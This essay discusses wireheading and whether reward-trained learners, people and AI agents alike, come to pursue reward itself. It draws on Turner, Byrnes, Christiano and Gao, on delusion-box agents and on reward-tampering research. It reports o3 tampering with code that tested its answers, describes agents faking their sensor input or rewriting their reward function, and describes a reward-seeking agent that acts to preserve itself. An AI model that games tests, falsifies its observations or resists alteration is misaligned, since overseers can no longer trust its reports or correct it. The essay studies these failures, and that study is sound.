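A learner could still come to want reward for its own sake. If Turner's pizza eater had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would have strengthened that thought, and he might have come to value reward itself. Turner calls a learner a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Byrnes gives two main reasons why learners mostly credit a reward to things in the world instead.

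One possible reason is **timing**. The credit may go mainly to whatever came slightly before the surprise. When a child sees the wrapper, smells the candy and then gets the reward, the wrapper and the smell come at the right time to get credit, but the reward signal doesn't, because it can't come before itself.

The other is **blocking**, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". The demon acts only when a reward differs from what the learner expected. Suppose candy brings a reward of 10 and a child has learned to value it at exactly 10. Years later she learns that eating candy also causes certain signals in her brain. Those signals predict the reward just as well as candy does, but there is no error left to correct, so the idea of the signals gains 0.1 × (10 − 10) = 0. If she had had both ideas from the beginning, they might have shared the credit and ended up with 5 each.

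In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking in rats. He taught them that a noise came before a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. The rats learned little fear of the light, because they could already predict the shock from the noise.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a related effect in a simple model of AI training. The solution a learner settles on can depend on which strategies it tries first, because strategies that succeed early get used more often.

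Blocking gives much less protection once someone takes a drug. The reward is far larger than she expected, which produces a large prediction error, and anything on her mind can get credit for the reward, such as the needle, the room, the friend who brought the drug, or the rush itself.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes a *weak* wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong* one, which is wanting nothing but reward. If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, which he isn't sure of, he thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one. Turner likewise guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without the pleasure.

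Even a weak desire for reward can lead someone to take the drug if the reward is large enough. Suppose the woman who rates the drug at −5 also cares slightly about reward for its own sake, so that each unit of reward she expects adds a tenth of a point to her rating. She still chooses her friends if she expects 100 units, which raises the drug's rating to 5, but she takes the drug if she expects 120, which raises it to 7.

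### Friends or experiences of friends?

In Byrnes's account, desires attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world. An agent whose model includes other people can therefore want a friend to be happy, not just to see the friend smile. This preference for something real would come entirely from reward.

But learning may not settle whether a person wants a friend to be happy or wants the experience of the friend being happy. In ordinary life the two nearly always come together, so rewards could strengthen a desire for either. Blocking favors whichever idea the child has first. Children probably think about people and toys before they think about their own experiences, which would favor a desire for the friend's actual happiness. This is speculative, but it would help explain why people with similar lives disagree about the machine, since they never had to tell the two desires apart.

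The model also makes the twins' trial week harder to interpret. A week of bliss would give Ruth the experience she lacks, but it would also train her value function, much as two doses trained the woman's. If Ruth then wanted to go back, it might be because she had discovered that reality never mattered to her, or because she was addicted. It would help to ask her before the trial which changes in her preferences she would count as learning something.

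### Does training favor learners that aim at reward?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected to Turner's argument. He said that among systems that understand the world well, one that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than one that tries to do the task. Training should therefore gradually select for systems that aim at reward. For example, if the trainer of Turner's robot never looks under the sofa, a robot that cares about reward will earn more than one that cares about trash, because it won't spend time cleaning there.

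Turner replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee that the learner will aim at it. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but people care about other things too. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors robots that seek reward, the goal or red things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) similarly treats reward as one of several aims a system could have that training would favor.

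Christiano answered that people have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. He also said that unless trainers take extraordinary care, what earns reward differs from what accomplishes the task all the time. If so, the robots in Turner's example wouldn't do equally well for long.

In the same discussion, Byrnes suggested that a learner that already cares about the task might deliberately avoid situations where the reward doesn't match how well it does the task, just as he avoids addictive drugs. This works best when such mismatches are rare and easy to recognize. It doesn't help much when they are small and everywhere, as when a person rating an AI system's answers always scores slightly flattering ones a bit higher.

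People can avoid heroin, but they can't avoid every dessert, compliment or pleasant half-truth. If Christiano's argument is right, they should drift somewhat toward pleasure in these small matters, and people do eat ice cream when they aren't hungry. He also thinks people's refusal of heroin is weak evidence against his argument, because brains do more than learn from reward.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described how a learner that aims at reward might arise:

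1. The learner can see its own reward as a number.
2. It becomes curious about the number and notices that its behavior affects it.
3. It asks itself whether to try to increase the number, and at first decides that this would be bad.
4. Training then makes it a little more likely to decide that this would be good, because that would bring more reward.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped lead to the essay, rejected the last step. The training methods he had in mind strengthen what the learner actually did, without working out what would have earned more reward. If the learner never decides to pursue a reward, they have no such decision to strengthen.

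But it is hard for a learner to refuse every time. If it has a one in a thousand chance of deciding in favor each time it considers the matter, the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand tries is about 63%. Another participant in the discussion thought the first attempt might be enough to hook it. Turner answered that simpler routines learned earlier may already be earning the reward, which would leave little for the new motive to improve.

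Wei Dai's story seems to fit people quite well, at least up to the third step. People can't see their reward signal, but they notice that some things feel good, and most eventually wonder whether to pursue the feeling directly. Some try it, but most don't give up everything else for it, which fits Turner's view that reward can become a secondary motive, behind others that formed earlier.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to ask when training would favor thinking about reward. The model classifies each attempt at a task according to whether the learner reasons about how to get reward. If a share *p* of attempts involve such reasoning, that share grows in roughly the way a successful gene spreads through a population, at a rate proportional to

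*p* × (1 − *p*) × (success with such reasoning − success without it)

Reasoning about reward and task-specific skills both improve with practice, and in principle both can become perfect. In a single environment, the learner can come to rely on reasoning about reward if it works better at the start or improves faster. This becomes more likely as the number of different environments grows, provided that such reasoning starts with an advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for the learner to come to rely on it.

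This makes sense, because knowing how to please a grader is useful in many tasks, while knowing where trash collects is useful in only a few. But the model assumes that getting better at doing a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way, which its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Nobody has fitted the model to people. If it did apply to them, the variety of human life would be a reason to expect at least a weak drive toward feeling good.

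### Do learners that plan pursue reward?

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods. These methods use the rewards a learner has received to adjust how likely it is to take each action, without a separate model of how the world works. Critics pointed out that this leaves out people, who plan, and many of the most capable AI systems.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that the claim fails even for the methods Turner kept within its scope. If a simple network learns that the left of two levers gives a reward, and the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network goes on choosing the left one forever. A second network, which can remember its recent rewards, is trained in the same way while the rewarded lever keeps changing. After training stops, it might try the old lever five times, get nothing, and switch to the other one without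 any retraining. A model-free method has then produced a learner that keeps track of where the reward is and goes there.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that such training never produces learners that pursue reward. But the environment is unusual, because the only thing about the good lever that stays the same is that it gives reward. Friends and food stay rewarding for years, so a person can do well by caring about them directly.

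The disagreement about planners is harder to resolve. In the discussion of his essay, Turner described an agent that has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it found. A blueberry in a maze would give it a reward of 100. Turner said the agent will stay out of the maze if it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it care about blueberries instead of raspberries. A critic replied that an agent able to predict such a large change has in effect predicted a large reward, and that any sensible planner would go and get that reward.

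Whether the learner enters the maze depends on how it scores its plans. A planner that adds up predicted rewards will enter, but one that uses a value function it can revise only through experience may stay out. Engineers can build either kind. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is close to the first kind. It knows the rules, so it can search ahead to positions where someone has won, but a person can't search ahead to the experience of heroin in that way.

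People seem to be somewhere in between. They go to see films because friends loved them, so a reward they have only heard about can affect their plans. Byrnes's assumption that reward has to be experienced is too strict if it means that testimony can't change a rating. But a friend's recommendation works partly because the listener has enjoyed other films, and people usually hear about heroin's pleasures along with its harms. Someone who heard only about the pleasures might well want to try it.

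Aiming at reward is also different from aiming at whatever earns it. One commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), thought that OpenAI's o3 wanted to "solve the task" in some kinds of coding work, where solving it included tampering with the code that tested its answers. The commenter doubted that o3 would have short-circuited its own reward if it could. Similarly, a student who cheats on exams to get good grades may have no interest in a drug that would make her feel as if she had got them.

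Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, seems right to conclude that a particular learner trained by reward may well turn out to seek reward, though this isn't true of such learners by definition.

### Is the human trainer just weak?

Leo Gao, also an AI researcher, accepts much of Turner's argument but is less reassured by it. He distinguishes the training algorithm from the policy it produces. A policy doesn't have to pursue reward. But some possible policies interfere with how reward is produced, for instance by changing the number that records it in a computer's memory, and these would score highest. Gao therefore expects a sufficiently powerful training algorithm to find them.

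He applies this to people by treating the brain's reward circuitry as the trainer and the rest of the brain as the policy. People identify with the rest of the brain and regard its aims as their own. They know that an electrode could produce enormous reward, but the circuitry, which is much less sophisticated, can't detect this until the current is on. Then it changes the rest of the brain to want more. On this view, people mostly escape wireheading because they can foresee how the circuitry would change them and avoid triggering it, and they become addicted when they fail to foresee this.

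A commenter replied that even a powerful algorithm can only strengthen behavior that occurs, and a clever learner can avoid the behavior. Gao answered that this assumes a trainer that makes small changes to whatever the learner already does, and that a more powerful trainer could have its own model of the world and choose experiments for the learner. He imagined human reward circuitry that could plan a little and subtly steer people toward addictive things before they realized what was happening.

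Other people do this, though the brain's own circuitry doesn't seem to. A dealer who gives away the first two doses knows how they will change the woman's value function, even if she doesn't. He can bring the drug to a party, call it something else, and wait until she has had a bad week. Her refusal depends on recognizing what she is being offered, and it becomes less reliable when the person making the offer can predict her better than she can predict herself.

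## Does caring about the real world come from learning, evolution or culture?

Byrnes's model explains how someone could turn down heroin even if all her desires had come from reward, but it doesn't show that people's desires do come from reward. Some of their attachment to the real world could be innate, and some may come from parents and friends. Byrnes argued about this with several readers in 2025, in the comments under his essay on "The Era of Experience".

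### Two conclusions from not wanting cocaine

One commenter didn't want to take cocaine and concluded that learning from reward within a single lifetime can't fully explain what people want. Byrnes doesn't want addictive drugs either, but he thinks the brain does learn from reward, so he concludes that learning from reward doesn't imply wanting cocaine.

They disagree about whether a person whose desires came only from her own rewards would want cocaine. Byrnes has good reason to say she wouldn't, since a drug she has never tried hasn't yet changed her value function. That answers this argument for an innate or cultural attachment to reality, but there could be better arguments for one.

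The commenter also described an imaginary environment in which any mistake is fatal. Nobody could learn from reward there, because nobody would get a second try. Yet people do cope with deadly things, so some other process must have done the learning for them. The commenter suggested evolution, which continues after any one creature dies. On this view, culture has added more, and each person's own learning adds only a little. A learner that has only its own rewards can care only about how things feel to it, and must inherit any concern for the world itself.

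Byrnes answers that evolution works partly through reward. Falls killed some of our ancestors, so people evolved a fear of heights. Because that fear makes a cliff edge unpleasant, people learn many flexible ways to stay safe without having to fall first. He grants that some behavior, such as vomiting, bypasses the reward system. He also grants that people copy each other a great deal, but thinks they do it because copying feels like a good thing to do.

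So Byrnes also gives evolution a large role, since it determines what people find rewarding. The dispute is over whether concern for the real world had to come ready-made from evolution or culture, or whether people can learn it from ordinary rewards such as food and company.

### A pill for a mathematician

The commenter asked why a mathematician would refuse a drug that made them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved at the time of the exchange. Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859, and it has since appeared on every list of the great unsolved problems, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

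Nobody is born wanting to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes guesses that mathematicians want to because it would satisfy their curiosity and make people admire them. He then imagined how one would respond to several offers:

- A pill promises the experience of figuring out something important and enjoying the admiration of people who matter, but no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician accepts, expecting to solve some other big problem.
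- A pill gives a false memory of having proved the hypothesis. The mathematician refuses.
- A pill gives the same good feeling that insight and admiration bring, without either. The mathematician asks whether it's something like cocaine, and refuses.
- Someone secretly hands over the proof and lets the mathematician take full credit. At least some mathematicians accept.

Accepting the first pill would show that the mathematician doesn't much mind which problem they solve, but not that they would be satisfied with the illusion of solving one, because they expect to solve a real problem.

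Byrnes explains the mathematician's refusal of a false memory of proving a theorem by saying that the memory contains neither insight nor admiration. This explanation seems hasty, because people enjoy remembering their successes, and someone who sincerely remembered proving a famous theorem would presumably be proud of it. The mathematician may be refusing because they want to have actually proved it. A better test would be a pill that supplies the whole experience of finding the proof and then of being admired for it for life. Someone who wanted only the experiences of insight and admiration should take it.

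Refusing the third pill suggests that the mathematician wants the things that have brought good feelings in the past more than the feelings themselves. The refusal could also come from fear of addiction.

The stolen proof is the most revealing offer because the theorem is true, the mathematician gets to read and understand the proof, and the applause comes from real people. Anyone who still refuses must care about having found the proof themselves, or about not being a fraud.

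All these answers are guesses, though a survey of mathematicians would be cheap. Researchers could ask them whether they would give up a year's salary so that someone else would prove a favorite conjecture after their death. A yes would be hard to explain by curiosity or a wish for admiration.

### Why stolen applause may not feel good

Byrnes explains why some people would refuse the stolen proof by distinguishing two kinds of reward. Rewards he calls "behaviorist" depend only on outside events, as when a robot gets +1 whenever someone presses a red button. He thinks many human social rewards also depend on what the person is thinking when the event happens.

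In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the drive to feel admired as roughly the desire for another person, say Ahmed, to feel pleasure when thinking about you, and compassion as the simpler desire for Ahmed to feel pleasure. In the 2026 version of the paper, he places the innate part of these drives in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while regions such as the cortex start without any knowledge and have to learn. Genes can't contain a description of Ahmed, so the drive can only be directed at him through what you have learned.

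Suppose a mathematician accepts the stolen proof, and a hall full of people stands up to clap. The applause is as loud as it would be for an honest winner, but she barely enjoys it because she is thinking that they admire whoever found the proof and would despise her if they knew. She would get the reward if she were thinking "they admire me". If she can imagine all this beforehand, the offer won't tempt her.

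The same idea could explain some of the reluctance to enter the experience machine. Once inside, a user believes her friends are real, so their affection should feel just as good. But she has to decide beforehand, when she still knows they won't be real. If this is why people refuse, they should mind imaginary friends much more than imaginary mountains, and people who care little about what others think or feel should be more willing to plug in.

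The first commenter gave an example with no audience. One button makes a rabbit disappear, and another makes it disappear painfully. You then take a pill that makes you forget, so your later feelings will be identical either way, but you would presumably press the first button. Byrnes doesn't think this needs a special mechanism, because people act on how good or bad an idea seems when they have it. The present-moment hedonist who blamed refusal on the unpleasant thought of the tank would agree that people choose based on their present thoughts. But on Byrnes's account, the person is trying to spare the rabbit and need not be seeking a pleasant thought.

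Another commenter asked why people don't exploit the drive by forming a group and admiring each other all day. Byrnes replied that friends do enjoy something like this, but that admiration means most when it comes from people who feel important to us. If Zoe admires him whatever he does, he will start to take her for granted and try to impress somebody else. A machine that supplied constant applause might have the same problem, unless it made the applause seem hard to win.

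The same commenter raised a harder case, a captured revolutionary who lets his captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret. The commenter suggested that evolution directed part of human motivation at how the world turns out, and that social pressure and reasoning determine the specific aim, which can then become resistant to change. Byrnes thinks ordinary rewards are enough to explain the prisoner's silence. In his view, pain pushes him to talk, the drive to be admired pushes him to keep quiet, and he does whatever seems more motivating on balance.

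To separate these explanations, suppose the captors will announce that the prisoner talked whatever he does, so his comrades will despise him either way. If he still keeps silent, he isn't doing it for their actual admiration. Byrnes could say that he is motivated by imagining how they would see him if they knew the truth. That may be right, but if imagined admiration always counts, it is hard to think of a sacrifice that would be evidence against Byrnes's account.

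Research on pride gives some support to the idea of an innate social reward. In an article by Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer describes pride as an internal reward that draws people toward acts that make others value them. His co-author Leda Cosmides added that people can't just "stumble about" and find out afterward what brings approval. In related research reported by UC Santa Barbara, the pride of Japanese participants closely tracked the evaluations of other Japanese people and of people in every other country in the study. We would expect this if pride evolved, but people everywhere may also have learned that others like much the same things.

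### The button and the wire

The first commenter doubted that reward alone could make a learner care about the right things. In the robot example, the reward comes when someone presses the red button. A very dumb robot would be happy to watch videos of the button being pressed, because they look the same as the real thing. A slightly smarter one would care about the actual button, and an even smarter one would notice the wire running from the button to its reward circuit. The commenter thought it was "awfully delicate" to make a learner that stops at the button.

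Byrnes replied that the robot would soon lose interest in the videos, because no reward follows them. He compared this to a depressed woman who puts on jazz she has always loved, finds it does nothing for her, and turns it off. Shorting the wire once, by contrast, would get the robot hooked. But the robot can understand wires perfectly well, and even keep a drawer of similar buttons in its basement, and still think pressing this button is the best thing in the world. Cutting into the wall would destroy the button and make the robot stop caring about it.

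The reply works, but the process that corrects the robot about the videos won't protect it from the wire. The robot can learn from experience to give up the videos because they bring no reward. The wire would bring plenty of reward, so experience can't teach the robot to stop pressing the button, and the robot is safe only as long as it never tries the wire.

People also have to avoid that first try. Evolution and culture could both give them reasons to stay away before they have any experience to learn from.

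### What evolution could have supplied

Paul Christiano doubts that reward explains all human motives. In the discussion of Turner's essay, he said that the details of people's fear of death and desire for their children's success don't seem to match the theory.

Byrnes's cliff example gives part of the answer. People may start with innate aversions to heights, suffocation and pain, and come to fear death once they understand what it is. A mother who has been happy thousands of times when her son was doing well could come to want him to do well even after she dies. But evolution presumably helps explain why parents find their own children's success so much more rewarding than that of their neighbors' children.

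In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes evolution as a slow outer process that trains a fast inner one, such as a brain. The outer process selects on results that can't be faked, such as death or the number of descendants. It learns very inefficiently. Gwern compares it to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, so a single bit of information has to cover millions of decisions. The inner process gets much richer signals and learns much faster, but the signals can mislead it. If they mislead it badly enough, the outer process eventually removes it.

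Researchers at DeepMind combined learning and selection to train programs to play capture the flag in a video game. During each match, the programs learned from points they got for events such as capturing a flag. A program could collect a lot of points and still lose, so the researchers also selected for winning in a population of 30 programs. They replaced weak programs with altered copies of strong ones, and the alterations could change how much reward a program got for each event. If evolution shaped people in a similar way, it only had to adjust their rewards until people who learned from them left enough descendants, and it didn't have to give them the idea that reality matters.

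Gwern uses pain as an example of a check that operates within one life. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Paul Brand worked for years on gloves and socks that would warn these patients about heat and pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. After the devices began giving electric shocks, Brand saw patients switch the system off, do the dangerous thing, and switch it back on.

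What these patients did is close to wireheading, although they were escaping a punishment rather than seeking bliss. Apparently people will tamper with a signal if they can switch it off. Part of the reason they leave their own pain and pleasure alone may be that they can't easily access the mechanisms that control them.

Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about suffering, makes a similar point about beliefs. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe it is relaxing on a beach. He also argues that animals content with false signals tend to leave fewer descendants. An addict, for example, may care more about the next dose than about food or sex. If a drug is common for long enough, evolution should favor animals that don't find it very rewarding.

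Natural selection would take a very long time to protect people against heroin, which went on sale only in 1898. Suppose one person in 200 uses heroin and, as a result, has half as many children as they otherwise would. A gene that fully protected people would then give its carriers only about 0.25% more children on average. In a simple model of selection, the gene would take around 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years, to spread from 1% of the population to 50%.

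Selection of this kind would also produce people who don't enjoy heroin, whereas most people who refuse it expect it to feel wonderful.

Evolution might still have given people a general distrust of false signals, since deception existed long before heroin. But animals often accept fakes. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that oystercatchers preferred a giant artificial egg to their own. People drink diet soda, which tastes sweet without sugar, and dote on puppies, which share some features with human babies. Evolution seems to have mostly attached rewards to particular cues, leaving animals and people to learn what those cues indicate.

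Tomasik's explanation for refusing the experience machine is that evolution made people care about others as well as themselves. He writes a parent's aims as a sum:

total = own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose a father's happiness is 6 and each child's is 8, for a total of 14. The machine would raise his happiness to 10, but without him each child's would fall to 3, and the total would be 13. He refuses, even though he would never find out that the children were unhappy. If he had no children or anyone else to care about, he would plug in. Tomasik adds that people want to create real art and knowledge, but he presents these values as more recent and partly cultural.

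### Learning from other people's ruin

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything it learned is lost. People can pass on some of what they learn. The simplest reason people avoid heroin may be that they have seen or heard what it does to others, so they don't need an innate aversion or a bad experience of their own. The drop in cocaine use after Len Bias's death fits this explanation well. But seeing the harm to someone else isn't always enough to deter people. A teenager who thinks only weak people get hooked can watch an uncle lose everything and still feel safe.

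Culture is hard to separate from learning by reward, because people teach each other partly by rewarding and punishing. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history.

In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests why people bother to punish others for breaking a norm. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol gets angry with her, partly because Doris will then see that Carol sides with honesty. Carol enjoys the approval she expects from Doris, and Ella presumably learns that lying makes people angry with her. The same thing could happen if Doris cared about baggy jeans instead. People could therefore come to despise drugs or artificial happiness even in a place where neither had ever hurt anyone.

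Gwern doubts that competition between cultures does much to make their beliefs accurate. Cultures rarely die out, their practices change quickly, and one seldom replaces another because it was right about a particular herb. He expects tradition to be most reliable where feedback is regular and clear, as in farming, and considers most traditional medicine useless. By this standard, a warning about heroin is fairly reliable because neighbors can see what happens to users, but no culture has had any feedback about a perfect experience machine.

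### What young children prefer

Jessica Taggart, Megan Heise and Angeline Lillard (2018) asked American children aged three to six whether they would rather do various activities for real or pretend to do them, and most preferred the real ones. This suggests that people don't need years of disappointment before they prefer real things to fakes. The children's preference grew between ages three and four and then stayed about the same. They often explained that the real activity was useful, and they tended to choose pretending when the real thing scared them or they didn't think they could do it.

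That sounds like a preference for reality as a means. You can't eat a pretend cookie, and a child finds this out early.

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) came closer to finding that children value the real thing for its own sake. They used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could make perfect copies of objects. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were deeply attached to, such as a blanket they slept with, than a copy of a favorite toy. In a second experiment, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy.

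A copied blanket is just as soft, so these children seem to have cared about something besides how it felt. They also had little time to learn that perfect copies disappoint. But they were attached to one particular blanket, which is more like loving a particular person than caring about reality in general.

Culture seems to affect which original objects people value. Nathalia Gjersoe, George Newman and colleagues (2014) found that American adults valued authentic items connected with a particular person, such as a sweater, more than Indian adults did. The two groups valued genuine dinosaur bones and moon rocks about equally.

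### How to tell the sources apart

Each source predicts a different pattern in who cares about reality:

| Main source | What would favor it |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The preference appears early in every society, and identical twins agree about the machine more than fraternal twins do |
| A person's own experience | People whom comfortable illusions have hurt care more, and those who have lived happily with good fakes care less |
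| Culture | Societies with similar living conditions differ, and adopted children resemble their adoptive families |

None of these observations would be decisive. Genes could affect answers about the machine through mood, for example, since Weijers found that people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept it. He also found that people interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in. Experience with convincing simulations might have changed their minds, or they might just have liked the technology to begin with. Studying people before and after they first spend a lot of time in virtual worlds would help to distinguish these explanations.

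It would also help to know whether the preference survives reflection. In the exchange with Byrnes, the commenter who gave the example of the revolutionary thought people might well want to wirehead after thinking about it enough, perhaps in virtual reality with artificial friends. The commenter favored holding off for now because someone might still discover a good reason not to do it and because waiting would bring more resources and security, but both reasons could eventually disappear.

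Byrnes found it hard to believe that any amount of reflection would make him accept a future without feelings of friendship and compassion. But people with artificial friends could have those feelings too, so he would disagree with the commenter about the machine only if he also minded that there was nobody there to befriend.

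## Which designs of artificial agent would choose the machine?

If we know exactly how an artificial agent scores its options, we can calculate whether it would choose the machine, whereas Byrnes and his critics could only guess what people would choose after enough reflection.

Suppose a robot looks after tomato plants for ten days. Each day, a program called the reward function gives the robot a reward equal to the share of plants that look healthy in the picture from its camera. The robot can water the plants, which keeps 80% of them healthy. Or it can hang a photo of perfect plants in front of the camera, which serves as its experience machine, and do nothing else. In that case, an average of only 30% of the plants are healthy over the ten days.

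The robot could score each plan by adding up the rewards it expects to receive:

signal score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀

Here r₁ is the reward on the first day, and so on. Or it could add up the value of what it expects to happen in the garden:

world score = u(s₁) + u(s₂) + … + u(s₁₀)

Here s₁ is the state of the garden that the robot's current model predicts for the first day, and u is how much the robot now values that state, measured by the share of plants that are actually healthy.

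Watering scores 8 under both rules. The photo scores 10 under the signal rule and 3 under the world rule. So although both robots know that the photo is only a photo, the one that uses the signal rule hangs it up and the one that uses the world rule waters the plants.

The two rules agree as long as nothing interferes with the signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes interference with a "self-delusion function", d:

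observed reward = d(inner reward)

A judge who sees the real situation gives the inner reward, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss. Normally d leaves this reward unchanged. If the agent makes its sensor always report 1, d turns every inner reward into 1, even after a loss.

An agent could also care about both scores. If it gives the world score a weight of *w* and the signal score a weight of 1 − *w*, the photo is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 7*w*, which is more than 8 when *w* is below about 0.29. Such an agent cares somewhat about the plants but still lets them die, much as some people in the surveys seemed to value reality but still chose the machine.

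### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a more powerful version of the photo, which they called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can tell it to replace any observation with another.

They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Each plans ahead using everything it has observed so far, and the agents differ mainly in what they try to maximize.

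**The reward-seeking agent** sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Before doing so, it has to be confident enough that there is a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and *r* the average reward it could earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

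*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 by honest work will use the box instead by the time it is about 83% sure the box will work, and it can become surer by exploring. It can work out that the box is worth using before it has used it, unlike the woman, who had to take a drug before its reward changed her choices.

**The goal-seeking agent** wants to reach a goal as soon as possible, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. It judges success only by its observations, so it can use the box to fake them. If the real work takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, it will try to use the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1% chance of existing.

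**The prediction-seeking agent** wants to predict its next observation correctly. It has the box show it something perfectly predictable.

**The knowledge-seeking agent** wants observations that rule out as many theories about its world as possible. It can't learn much from a program it wrote itself, so it won't keep using the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this conclusion depends on what the box can do. The argument assumes, for example, that the box can't produce truly random observations, which the agent could never predict.

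Ring and Orseau compare the box to drug use. The reward-seeking agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still see the world clearly and reason about it, much as a person with an electrode in the brain's reward system could. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which is closer to Nozick's machine.

An agent in the box could still do harm. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. If losing its code would end its supply of perfect rewards, the reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent that aims only to survive. They show this only for a simple case, and they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

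They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But most people who build a robot want it to do something other than learn, such as water tomatoes.

### Agents that care about what they can't see

Bill Hibbard looked for a design that would suit more purposes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) illustrates his approach with an example about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is glad that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his model of the world, not on what he can see. Watching a film would change what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

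His agents work in a similar way. They first use their actions and observations to learn a model of their surroundings, and then calculate how good things are according to that model. If an agent isn't sure what is going on, it averages over the possibilities:

value = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × value of the state)

In one of his examples, a switch stays on or off for four steps, and then chance decides its next position. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain about three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. It could instead use a delusion box to choose what it sees, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

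If the agent scored 1 whenever its guess matched what it *saw*, it could use the box to show itself that guess every time and average 1.

Hibbard's agent values something in the world for its own sake, but its reason for avoiding the box is only instrumental, because it needs to see in order to guess well and the box would blind it. Hibbard notes that in a world with no chance events, an agent that had learned a perfect model would gain nothing from further observation. It would then have no instrumental reason to avoid the box, unless using it did damage. People who value reality for its own sake might still refuse, because they want to be in touch with the world even when they have nothing left to find out or do.

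Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the same reason for avoiding meth that Turner gives for avoiding the wire. Meth would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. In his earlier paper, he proves that agents won't change their own aims unless the change is an improvement by their present standards, assuming, among other things, that nothing else can read or alter the agent's program.

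But an agent can protect its aims and still use the box. The proof also covers agents that care only about reward. Such an agent would keep that aim and use the box to satisfy it. Hibbard's refusal of meth depends on his aims being about his health and his wife.

His method is also difficult in practice because the designer has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned a model of the world. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent then has to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health, and may find nothing. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two small examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

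### Using today's reward function

The tomato robot could also get a perfect score by rewriting its reward function to return 1 whatever the camera shows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a separate problem from giving the camera a false image, because it needs a different solution.

Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and Θₜ the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total, over all future times, of

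R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

An agent that makes its choice at time *k* could instead use

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The only change is from Θₜ to Θₖ. The agent now judges every future state by its current reward function, so a plan scores no higher for leading to a reward function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and credit the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

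This stops the robot from wanting to rewrite its reward function, but not from wanting to hang up the photo. Today's reward function examines camera pictures, and it would rate a picture of perfect plants very highly. To solve both problems, the robot has to apply today's reward function to what it believes about the plants, which is close to Hibbard's proposal. The table gives the robot's scores over ten days:

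| What the robot adds up | Water the plants | Rewrite the reward function | Hang up the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards it will receive | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Today's reward function, applied to future camera pictures | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Today's reward function, applied to the plants its model predicts | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Judging plans by today's reward function creates a problem if that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that rewards rocks. The agent can get the mistake corrected by passing the user, or it can step on switches that change what earns a reward.

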